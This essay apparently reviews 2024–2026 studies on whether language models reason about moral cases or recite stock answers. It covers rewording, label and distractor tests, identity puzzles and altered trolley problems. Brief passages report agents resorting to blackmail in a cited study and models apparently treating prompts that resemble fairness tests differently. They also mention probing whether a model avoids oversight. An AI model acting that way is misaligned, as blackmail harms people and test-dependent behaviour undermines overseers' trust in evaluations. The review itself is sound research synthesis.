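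Every model gave more outcome-based reasons when the groups differed in size and more duty-based reasons when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This counts against a fixed script, because a model that recited the same defence of human dignity every time would not show this pattern. The sensitivity is modest, though, since "save the most lives" is not available as a reason when both groups are the same size.

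Preference training can change a model's reasons much more than its choices. Samway and colleagues compared 12 versions of one model, each trained on a different set of preferred answers. The original scored 0.17 on the scale of reasons and saved the larger group 57% of the time. After training on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, it scored 0.41 but saved the larger group only 61% of the time. Training on another dataset raised the score less, to 0.27, but raised the rate of saving the larger group more, to 66%. How a model justifies a choice seems to depend at least partly on whose preferences it was trained on.

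Nunes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the abstract values models endorsed did not match their verdicts on concrete cases, a mismatch they called "moral hypocrisy". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites that result and a 2022 study by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Both studies tested older models, and people don't always live up to their stated values either. But mimicry is a clearer sign of recitation than high-minded language is, because the model gives different reasons for the same case depending on who seems to be asking.

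### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reach the same verdicts as most people do so for similar reasons. People and seven models labelled the same 500 short cases and chose their reasons from fixed lists. The study's three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of cases.

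The models' reasons matched people's less well. In one group of cases, someone gives an excuse for not doing what they are supposed to do, and the annotator must say whether the excuse is reasonable and why. One person, asked whether they should be paying cash at a toll booth, replies "No because I stole this car." All three human annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether the driver owes the toll. All the models rejected it too, but gave "morally wrong" as the main reason. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 38% of the time, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

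This is close to recitation as defined here. The model responds to the word "stole" with a familiar verdict, which happens to be correct, without working out how the excuse relates to the duty. Several models also classed a much more innocent excuse as morally wrong, in which a person who is supposed to walk the dog soon says that they walked it yesterday. When explaining these cases, models referred to promise-keeping much less often than people did, and more often to harm, respect and justice.

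However, the models may have interpreted the categories differently, and people also disagreed with each other about reasons. When annotators could pick several principles for a case, the overlap between two people's choices averaged 0.42 (1 would mean identical sets), not much higher than the 0.35 between a person and a model. The leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69. There were only five annotators, with broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so the models' agreement with one another is more striking than their distance from people.

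*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar pattern in judgments about motives. Five models read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with those from two earlier human samples. Like people, most of the models rated the doctor more favorably for speaking up.

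On average, people rated the doctor's wish to help others practically the same whether or not the doctor reported the fraud, while the models' ratings were between 0.65 and 3.52 points higher when the doctor reported it. People also saw more hostility towards colleagues in a doctor who reported the fraud, but the models mostly did not. The models thus described a kinder and less complicated whistleblower than people did. That would fit a familiar story about brave whistleblowers, although Wu and Dreher say that their data cannot establish the cause. They list training text, post-training and the way models use rating scales among the possible causes.

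High correlations can hide such differences. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the press almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08, even though its average ratings for the four versions of the story had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found the same problem when ChatGPT rated 60 situations. Its ratings were highly correlated with those of 940 people but clearly different in 52 of the situations.

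### How uniform the answers are

Models also draw on fewer values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared people's comments on 1,618 personal dilemmas with the justifications of ten models, sorting the values in both into 60 types. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

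The models and the commenters shared nine of their top ten values, so the models' morality was not unusual. The models mostly left out less common considerations, such as child welfare and communication. This gap was widest in dilemmas that divided the commenters, where users would presumably benefit most from hearing more than the usual points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. Russo and colleagues compared thousands of different people with ten models, which they asked the same question repeatedly. A single thoughtful person who answered 1,618 dilemmas would also return to a few favourite values, and we would usually admire that as consistency. A narrow vocabulary is a sign of recitation only if the model brings up values such as autonomy where they aren't at stake, and researchers can't detect that by counting values.

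*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from different developers using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed systematically by developer in how much weight they gave each kind, but most gave more weight than the average American does to the concerns typical of liberals. The samples of questions and answers were small, and the results are preliminary.

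Post-training could produce this narrowing even if raters only slightly preferred one kind of answer. In a common form of preference training, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give a stock answer and a specific one, and the stock answer earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, the stock answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 50, the same difference in reward raises it to more than 99%.

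In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. The models soon gave the rewarded side's answer by default, including on topics outside the training questions. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly asked.

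This happened mostly because the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the view described in the prompt, not because they refused. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained them to recognise the two views, much of the ability came back, while their default answers stayed largely the same. Commercial post-training mixes many goals, so it may do less damage than this deliberately one-sided training. But if something similar happens in practice, a model that gives a stock answer about ethics might know the other considerations and not mention them by default, as Zhu and Lazar's results suggest, or it might have become worse at recognising them. Asking it directly for the other side of the argument would help to distinguish these cases.

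### Why readers are poor judges

People tend to like what models write about morality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. The students' passages were the best from a class of 68. Before they knew a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous than the students'.

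The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. Across ten pairs, the average participant favoured GPT-4 on virtue only about one more time than they favoured the student, and on intelligence about three more times. Participants then learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% identified the computer's passage more than half the time. Most said word choice and length helped them.

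A later study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared a model's advice with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. People rated the model's advice as highly as his or higher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told *Scientific American* that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average opinion of crowd workers "casually evaluating a situation" over Appiah's judgment.

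*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues instead that readers are responding to the prose. This is plausible. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students' (405 characters on average, against 324). On an armed robbery, GPT-4 referred to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man". GPT-4's wording sounds more educated, but the student makes much the same point. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have played a part, and note that it is hard to separate from content, since readers infer what a writer means partly from word choice.

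Style may affect agreement indirectly, by shaping readers' guesses about who wrote a text. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people justifications written by humans and by two versions of GPT-3.5, a much older model. Participants agreed with the model more often than with people in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. However, they agreed less with a text when they believed a machine had written it, whoever the real author was. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected their guesses about the author, but were not themselves associated with agreement. Polished prose can therefore reduce agreement if it makes readers think a machine wrote the text.

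Even if style had no effect on these ratings, they could not show whether a model was reciting or reasoning, because participants saw only one finished answer to each question. A user who asks a chatbot for advice normally sees only one as well.

### Justifications about AI itself

There seems to be no comparable study of how models justify their answers about AI ethics. None of Kasat and colleagues' dilemmas involves AI, and Samway and colleagues' study uses a self-driving car only to ask whom to save.

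Some of these methods would transfer poorly to discussions of AI ethics. Russo and colleagues compared the range of values in models' answers with the range in people's. This works because Reddit users bring up many different values, but published guidelines on AI converge on about five principles, so a model that listed those five every time could look human by this measure. Kohlberg's stages would be even less useful, since almost any sentence about fairness or human rights would score at stage 5 or above.

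The toll booth question is a better example to follow because it tests whether the reason fits the case. Suppose a company says it needn't tell job applicants that software ranks them, because the software runs on renewable energy. An answer that only condemns the lack of transparency reaches a sensible verdict but doesn't point out that the excuse is irrelevant. If the company says instead that a manager reads every application before seeing the ranking, the excuse has some force and deserves a reply. A model that responds to both excuses with the same paragraph about transparency is probably reciting it.

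A model's answers to questions about itself are also hard to interpret because there are no human answers to compare them with. Nobody knows, for example, how often people would accept being switched off by their developer, or what reasons they would normally give. Uniform wording is also less suspicious here, because a developer may have trained the model to give one particular answer. If a model says it supports human oversight, a safety tester can learn more by giving it a chance to avoid that oversight and watching what it does.

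## The same question put in a different form

A model that relies on familiar phrases may change its verdict when someone rewords a question, because the new wording can remove those phrases. Rewording should have little effect on a model that works from the facts.

### How to count a changed verdict

To measure invariance, the tester writes new versions of a case that keep every morally relevant fact. A new version may change the wording, the labels or order of the options, the narrator's viewpoint or the format of the answer. It may also change the language, but this introduces differences between the training texts in each language. The tester then counts how often the verdict changes.

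This count means little by itself, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even a model that gives the same verdict 90% of the time will give two different verdicts 18% of the time when asked the identical question twice. Rewording has an effect only if it changes verdicts more often than exact repetition does.

If a model blames the landlord in a dispute with probability p under one wording and q under another, the two verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When each wording is repeated, the average rate of disagreement is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The excess is the difference between these rates, (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, 42% of verdicts change between wordings and 33% change on repetition, an excess of 9 percentage points.

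Rewording a question adds changed verdicts only in proportion to the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of ten points adds just one changed verdict in a hundred. Testers who ask each version once can therefore miss a real effect, and those who never repeat the original can report an effect that is only chance. Asking each version many times and comparing the rates directly works better.

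### Everyday conflicts retold

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the core conflict.

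| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface details, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| An added hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The narrator's viewpoint | 24.3% |
| The explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model gave free advice | 55.0% |
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt did not all agree) | 8.3% |

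Surface edits probably had a small effect on verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they changed no more verdicts than repetition did. The 7.5% is how often the single verdict on an edited post differed from the majority verdict in three runs of the original, while the 8.3% is how often those three runs disagreed with one another. When three runs disagree, usually only one departs from the majority, so one further run would depart from it on fewer than 8.3% of posts. If each post has two plausible verdicts, the figure would be between 2.8% and 5.5%, which is below the 7.5% for edited posts. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, whose three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts but whose verdict changed on 7.3% after a surface edit.

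Retelling a post in the third person had a much larger effect, changing 27.3% of verdicts. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes. People have a stake in their own quarrels, so a reader may reasonably discount their accounts more than an outsider's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can also change how deliberate an act seems.

Another retelling kept the first person and removed only the forum's style, so that "AITA" (the forum's abbreviation for its standard question) became "Am I at fault". This changed 21.3% of verdicts, which is harder to excuse. Most posts on the forum end with the other person getting the blame, and the models have presumably read many of them. A model that was partly predicting the forum's verdict might change its own once a post no longer looked like a forum post. Both kinds of retelling moved verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming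 both or neither, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

A hint may count as evidence, so adding one can change more than a question's wording. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody when his post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas simply agreeing with the user would have reduced them.

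Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that verdicts depend more on how testers set up the task than on how they tell the story. The figures in the table that appear to support this come from different samples. They tested the changes of set-up on 100 unedited posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other person, and these verdicts were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of difficult posts, so repetition alone would probably have changed more than 8.3% of its verdicts.

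If a model's verdict changes when it is asked to explain first, that may also be a good sign, because the verdict can then depend on the explanation. In Samway and colleagues' trolley experiments, models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, which suggests that the written reasoning can affect the verdict.

Across the larger set of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of free-form answers, compared with 38.2% when they had to choose a verdict first. Another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66.1% of it, so some of the 55% is probably sorting error. But the fall in blame is large, and free-form advice is closest to what ordinary users receive, so a benchmark that forces a verdict may be measuring behaviour they seldom see.

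Longer reasoning did not clearly help. Four models designed to reason before answering, including DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the 1,200 posts. Where their chains of thought showed them rechecking a conclusion under all three set-ups, the verdicts agreed across the set-ups 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never rechecked. Difficult posts probably caused both the rechecking and the disagreement, since when one model rechecked its verdict on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time.

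### How a label can look like a moral preference

Some published findings about models' values turned out to depend on how the options were labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's experiment based on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Takemoto had reported that models share some human preferences, such as saving more people.

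Oh and Demberg first gave 50,000 of these dilemmas to Llama 2 7B, a small model. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", it chose each about half the time. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

The reversal came from an imbalance in how Takemoto's program assigned options to labels. With balanced labels, a model that always chose the same one would appear to have no preferences. But among dilemmas where the groups differed in size, "Case 1" saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to save the larger group 75% of the time. It would also appear to prefer pets to humans and old people to young ones, because the program assigned those options unevenly too. A model that always chose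 the second option would appear to have the opposite preferences.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and tested four open models with 16 forms of the prompt. Relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, and between 36% and 53% of those from the other three. Only 12.6% of the large model's answers stayed the same in all 16 forms. That figure exaggerates the model's inconsistency, because each change altered only about a fifth of its answers on average. If the changes had acted independently, only about 3% of the answers would have stayed the same throughout. The temperature was also high enough that some answers would have changed if the same prompt had been repeated.

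Oh and Demberg infer that the models lack the capability to reason morally in dilemmas. It seems safer to conclude only that the models had no firm preference in many of these cases. Someone who sees no moral difference between saving a fit pedestrian and an unfit one, but must answer in one word, has to choose on some trivial ground. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving people over pets, where most of us do have a view. Accuracy was high across the different prompts when one option killed nobody, so the instructions themselves were not the main difficulty. Many of the invalid replies said that the model could not choose between two cases that both involved deaths. Oh and Demberg consider such replies good in principle but had to discard them.

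### Foul smells and other distractions

Another kind of test keeps the wording of the question and adds irrelevant text before it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short passage before each moral case and began the case with "Later". The passage described something pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They removed passages about serious events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

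In one set of cases, the model had to choose between following and breaking a common moral rule. Shaw and colleagues divided the probability of the rule-following answer by the combined probability of both answers. They averaged the results over both orders of the options, which cancels out a simple bias toward the first one.

Unpleasant passages lowered this figure by more than 30 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But every kind of passage lowered it in that model. Compared with neutral passages, the largest average drop from unpleasant ones in clear cases was just over ten points. Much of the larger drop therefore came from putting any extra text before the case.

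The three models with the largest effects had only three or four billion parameters. GPT-4.1 also followed the rules slightly less often in clear cases after an unpleasant passage, but the passages mostly had no significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour. Longer case descriptions also seemed to reduce the passage's influence. On forum posts averaging more than 2,000 characters, the biggest rise in verdicts blaming everyone was 7.1 points.

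In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), Saim and Jiang added an emotional state to each case without changing the act. Positive emotions generally made the seven models more accepting of the act and negative emotions made them less so, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. Smaller models shifted more. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift, so the effect seems specific to the models, perhaps because they associate gloomy words with wrongdoing.

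Remorse is an exception that makes this harder to interpret. It is a negative emotion, but it made the models judge acts as more acceptable. Saim and Jiang call this paradoxical, yet many people are more lenient towards someone who regrets what they did. A tester who assumes emotion is irrelevant will therefore sometimes penalise a model for taking account of a detail that should affect the judgement.

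The same problem affects *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), in which added context usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. The context concerned consequences, emotions or relationships, and consequences had the largest average effect. If keeping a promise would lead to someone's death, a model ought to be more willing to break it. The result is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to context than of a failure of invariance.

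### An identity hidden in a puzzle

Hospitals and employers have reason to worry about a model's bias by gender or ethnicity. Fairness tests usually state these traits openly, as in "an Asian woman", but in real use a model may have to infer them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether this makes a difference.

Three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, each about one person whose identity was not given, and marked which of two options was better for that person. Fourteen models first chose an option with no information about identity. They then saw the same dilemma with four possible people, A to D, and answered again, assuming that one of the four was the person described.

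In the direct version, a list stated each person's gender and ethnic or religious group. In the puzzle version, the model had to work these out from clues such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". Each puzzle had only one solution, and the models solved nearly all of them. Even on the hard puzzles, the 13 models in the main results identified both attributes at least 91% of the time, and almost all the failures were unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

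Shafiei and colleagues compared each decision with the one the model had made without knowing who the person was. The *against* rate is the share of decisions originally benefiting the person that no longer did so once the model knew the person's identity. The *in-favour* rate is the share of decisions originally not benefiting the person that did so once the model knew. If a model had originally helped the person in 50 dilemmas and stopped helping in five of them, its against rate would be 10%.

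When the puzzle replaced the list, the average against rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, from 10.3% to 14.7%, while the in-favour rate rose by only 0.9. These averages cover 13 of the 14 models and exclude one that gave no usable answer to 91.3% of the questions. The in-favour rate minus the against rate fell by 10.6 points for Qwen3 VL 8B and by 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose for three models, by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.4 for Qwen3-235B.

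Shafiei and colleagues call the general pattern *performative compliance*. On their account, post-training teaches a model to respond carefully to an explicit identity label because the label resembles a fairness test, but this care weakens when the model has to infer the same identity. This would be recitation triggered by a few words. The model wouldn't have to detect a test, since it could simply have learned to give kinder answers to prompts that contain such labels.

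The against rate also rose for groups that fairness training is less likely to protect, from 10.1% to 14.6% for White people and from 10.3% to 14.7% for men. It rose most for Hispanic people, from 11.7% to 17.4%. For every group, more models shifted against it than towards it, but this was statistically significant only for women (11 of 13 models, p = 0.022), and that result would not survive a standard correction for testing eight groups. The puzzle seems to have made many models less generous to everybody, which differs somewhat from making them less fair.

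Working through seven logical clues could itself have changed how a model treated the dilemma, whatever the clues were about. Shafiei and colleagues reply that a mere distraction should have raised both rates equally. This does not follow, because solving a puzzle might make a model answer in a stricter, more rule-bound way, which would mostly count against the person.

Their control experiment is more informative. They kept the structure of the puzzles but made them about favourite numbers and letters, and indicated identity with first names such as Brad and Keisha. The table shows the drop from the direct version, in percentage points, in the in-favour rate minus the against rate.

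| Model | Puzzle about identity | Irrelevant puzzle, with names |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.1 | −2.6 |

In the three small models, the irrelevant puzzle produced nearly the whole effect, so there is little reason to attribute the effect to the missing label. The puzzle explains much less of the effect in Gemini and DeepSeek, and none of it in Grok. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the shift in the larger models is caused by whether the label is visible.

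But the control has no explicit labels either. If the absence of labels made a model less fair, the right-hand column should show a clear drop for the larger models too, unless a name works as well as a label. Another experiment suggests that a name doesn't always do so. Gemini's score fell by about 29 points when Shafiei and colleagues used names without a puzzle, but by only one point when they included an irrelevant puzzle. The names lowered the scores of nine of the 14 models and raised those of the other five. Performative compliance doesn't explain why adding a puzzle should almost remove the effect of names.

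The scores also depended heavily on the question's wording. Shafiei and colleagues tried three other phrasings on 20 of the dilemmas. Gemma 2 9B scored +13.4 with "If individual X turns out to be the ..." and −29.7 with "Suppose for a moment that individual X is ...". The difference is many times the effect they set out to measure, although 20 dilemmas is a small sample.

The study still gives good reason not to trust a fairness score from prompts that state identity explicitly when the model will have to infer it. It is much weaker evidence that models behave well because the prompt looks like a test.

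### Conflicts between answers

A model can also contradict itself across different questions. Wasson and colleagues found consistent rankings in 36 of 60 sets of choices, far more than chance would produce. Each set contained all 21 pairings of seven moral violations. There are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways to choose one violation from each pair, and only 5,040 fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 sets.

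It is less clear that the rankings concerned morality. In one set of vignettes, Grok's answers ranked physical harm as the worst violation when the options appeared in their original order and as the second least bad when Wasson and colleagues reversed them. A model that always chose the first option could produce a perfect ranking if the questions listed the violations in a consistent sequence, and reversing the options would then reverse the ranking. Most of the models were less extreme, but only GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had rankings that held after the reversal in any set of vignettes, and GPT-5.2's held in three of six.

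A model that serves many people might reasonably have several rankings and use a different one each time. Wasson and colleagues also tested for this. If P(A, B) is the probability of judging A worse than B, any mixture of rankings must satisfy P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1. For example, a model that draws on such a mixture and always judges A worse than B and B worse than C must also always judge A worse than C. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, so the models' variation was mostly not the kind that representing several consistent moral outlooks would produce.

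In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant where a chemical leak is developing, and must decide whether to intervene without waiting for the legal review its instructions require. The others concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and disclosing a company's data policy. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, which varied with details such as the size of the spill or the price. Each model answered every combination 100 times.

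Their stability score measures how consistent the rate of a given decision is across five wordings of a question. They calculate the variance of the five rates and subtract the variance that chance would produce with 100 answers per wording. At a single level of stakes, the score is 1 − √(v / 0.30), where v is the remaining variance and 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. Suppose a model intervenes 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time under the five wordings. The variance is 0.025 and chance accounts for 0.002 of it, so the score is about 0.72. If the model always intervened under two wordings and never under the other three, the score would be zero.

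Rewording alone changed how often a model made a decision by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. The largest change was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models. With 100 answers per wording, chance cannot explain gaps this large. However, these are worst cases, each the widest gap a model showed across 15 combinations of scenario and stakes.

The models also responded to the stakes, and the decision rate clearly went back and forth as the stakes rose in only 5 of the 27 pairings of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. A model that changes its decision this sharply has a threshold between those prices, and near it a slight effect of wording could change nearly every answer. A gap of 99 points might then mean that the wording mattered about as much as a modest change in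 price, or that it decided the matter by itself. The worst-case figures are consistent with either.

### People are inconsistent too

Professional philosophers also change their moral judgments for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed people related dilemmas in different orders. Two such dilemmas might be whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push someone into its path. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics. In the 2015 study, neither a period of reflection nor claimed expertise on the subject reduced the effect.

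Order effects alone are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason, but the comparison with people has limits. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge may try to be consistent when judging the next case, so the order of whole dilemmas can affect people through their reasoning. That can't explain why a model that sees one dilemma at a time changes its answer when "Case 1" becomes "(A)". Oh and Demberg also cite research on surveys in which typing errors and scrambled letters changed models' answers, although people are known to cope well with both.

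Surroundings can affect people as well. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute whether such experiments are valid. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people. To find out, researchers would have to give models and people the same versions of the same cases.

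### What a changed verdict is evidence of

When a model's verdict changes more often after a question is put in a different form than when the same question is repeated, something other than the stated moral facts has influenced it. Recitation is one possible cause, if the new version lacks the phrase or genre that prompted the familiar answer. But the model may also be indifferent between the options, tend to choose the first one, or be responding to relevant information in the new wording. Testers can check for these other causes by allowing "no preference" as an answer, balancing the order of the options, and asking people whether the new version gives them any reason to change their minds.

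The facts can influence a model's verdict even if the verdict changes when the question is reworded. Libert and colleagues' models mostly responded to rising stakes, even though rewording could shift their decisions dramatically. A verdict can also stay the same without the facts influencing it, because a model can repeat stock advice about AI ethics under almost any rewording.

Models' answers to questions about themselves may vary more with phrasing. Libert and colleagues cite Gausen and colleagues (2026), who found that whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended more on how the question was phrased than on which model was asked. They also cite Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found that calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected how often it resorted to blackmail more than removing the conflict with its goals did. A developer who asks about shutdown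 with only one phrasing could therefore get a misleading answer, even after asking a thousand times.

The size of a wording effect is easier to judge when compared with the effect of changing a fact. In the triage case, suppose that rewriting the hospital's request as an exam question makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to recommend oversight. If raising the doctors' error rate from 6% to 7% lowers that probability by the same amount, the wording effect is a minor problem that the hospital can reduce by asking the question in several ways. If raising the error rate to 40% makes no difference, the model's advice depends on how the question is worded but not on how often the doctors make mistakes.

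## Altered and unfamiliar cases

Rewording a case tests whether irrelevant details affect a model's answer. Researchers also need to test whether the model responds to relevant ones. They can change an important fact and check whether the answer changes accordingly, or remove the cues that mark a story as a textbook problem and check whether the model still identifies what is at stake.

### Famous dilemmas with a different answer

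Models give very consistent answers to the best-known dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models said they would pull the lever in the standard trolley problem, and the eighth declined to choose. When pressed to decide, all eight said Heinz was justified in stealing the drug. So many people have written about these two cases that the models could have answered from memory. If someone alters a case so that the usual answer is plainly wrong, memory and reasoning should lead to different verdicts.

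cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, an online collection of trick questions, made about the simplest change possible. The trolley is heading towards five dead people, and the lever would divert it onto a track where a living person is tied up. Pulling the lever would therefore kill someone and save nobody. Of the models tried in 2024, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly. Another question puts a dead cat into Schrödinger's box and asks how likely it is to be alive a day later. No model reliably answered zero without extra hints.

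These were informal trials, and a wrong answer has more than one explanation. An assistant might take "dead" for a slip and answer the question it thinks the user meant. People also make this kind of mistake. cpldcpu compares it to the Einstellung effect, in which someone applies a practised routine to a problem that only looks familiar. Asking the model to list who is alive before it decides would help distinguish these explanations. If it lists one living person and five dead ones but still pulls the lever, it hasn't misread the case, and recitation is the most likely explanation.

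Logic puzzles allow a better experiment because their answers can be checked. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them trivial, then moved the same trivial problems into unfamiliar settings. With the familiar wording, even models trained to reason gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better in the unfamiliar settings. Since only the setting had changed, the familiar wording must have caused much of the failure. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in eleven models, using 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but clearly worse than people on the altered versions.

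The same control would work for moral cases. Suppose floodwater is heading for a mortuary that holds five bodies, and opening a gate would send it into an occupied house instead. If a model leaves the gate shut but pulls the lever in the trolley problem where the five people on the track are already dead, it can reason about such a choice and is probably reciting in the trolley case. If it gets both wrong, it has a more general problem.

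### Whether models still fail in 2026

There seem to be no published results for the dead-people trolley problem with this year's models. The best recent evidence comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on look-alikes, which have the form of a riddle but a literal answer. An example from cpldcpu's collection is a version of the riddle of the Sphinx in which the creature walks on four legs in the morning, the afternoon and the evening. Almost any four-legged animal is a correct answer, but the original answer, a human being, is not.

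The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, some models completed it almost word for word in up to 43% of cases, and those that did so more often also solved more of the genuine riddles. Still, the models reasoned more literally about the look-alikes than about the genuine riddles, so the form of the question didn't completely determine their approach.

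The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better than the average suggests, scoring 91% overall. If both kinds of question counted equally, it must have got at least 82% of the look-alikes right, even if it solved every genuine riddle. The weakest, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 58.5% overall.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found the same kind of error in probability. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version where it was the wrong choice. So models from the first half of 2026 still sometimes answered the famous question instead of the one they were asked, though the best of them may have done this much less often. These tests did not involve ethics, so they show only that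 the error persists, not how often it affects moral advice.

### When the altered case has no agreed answer

If the five people in a trolley problem are already dead, the right answer reverses, because diverting the trolley would kill one person and save no one. Few other changes to a moral dilemma have such a clear effect. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems, with victims who included lobsters, sentient robots and the decision-maker's best friend. People disagree about how much most of these changes should matter, so a model that gives the same verdict despite them may have a good reason.

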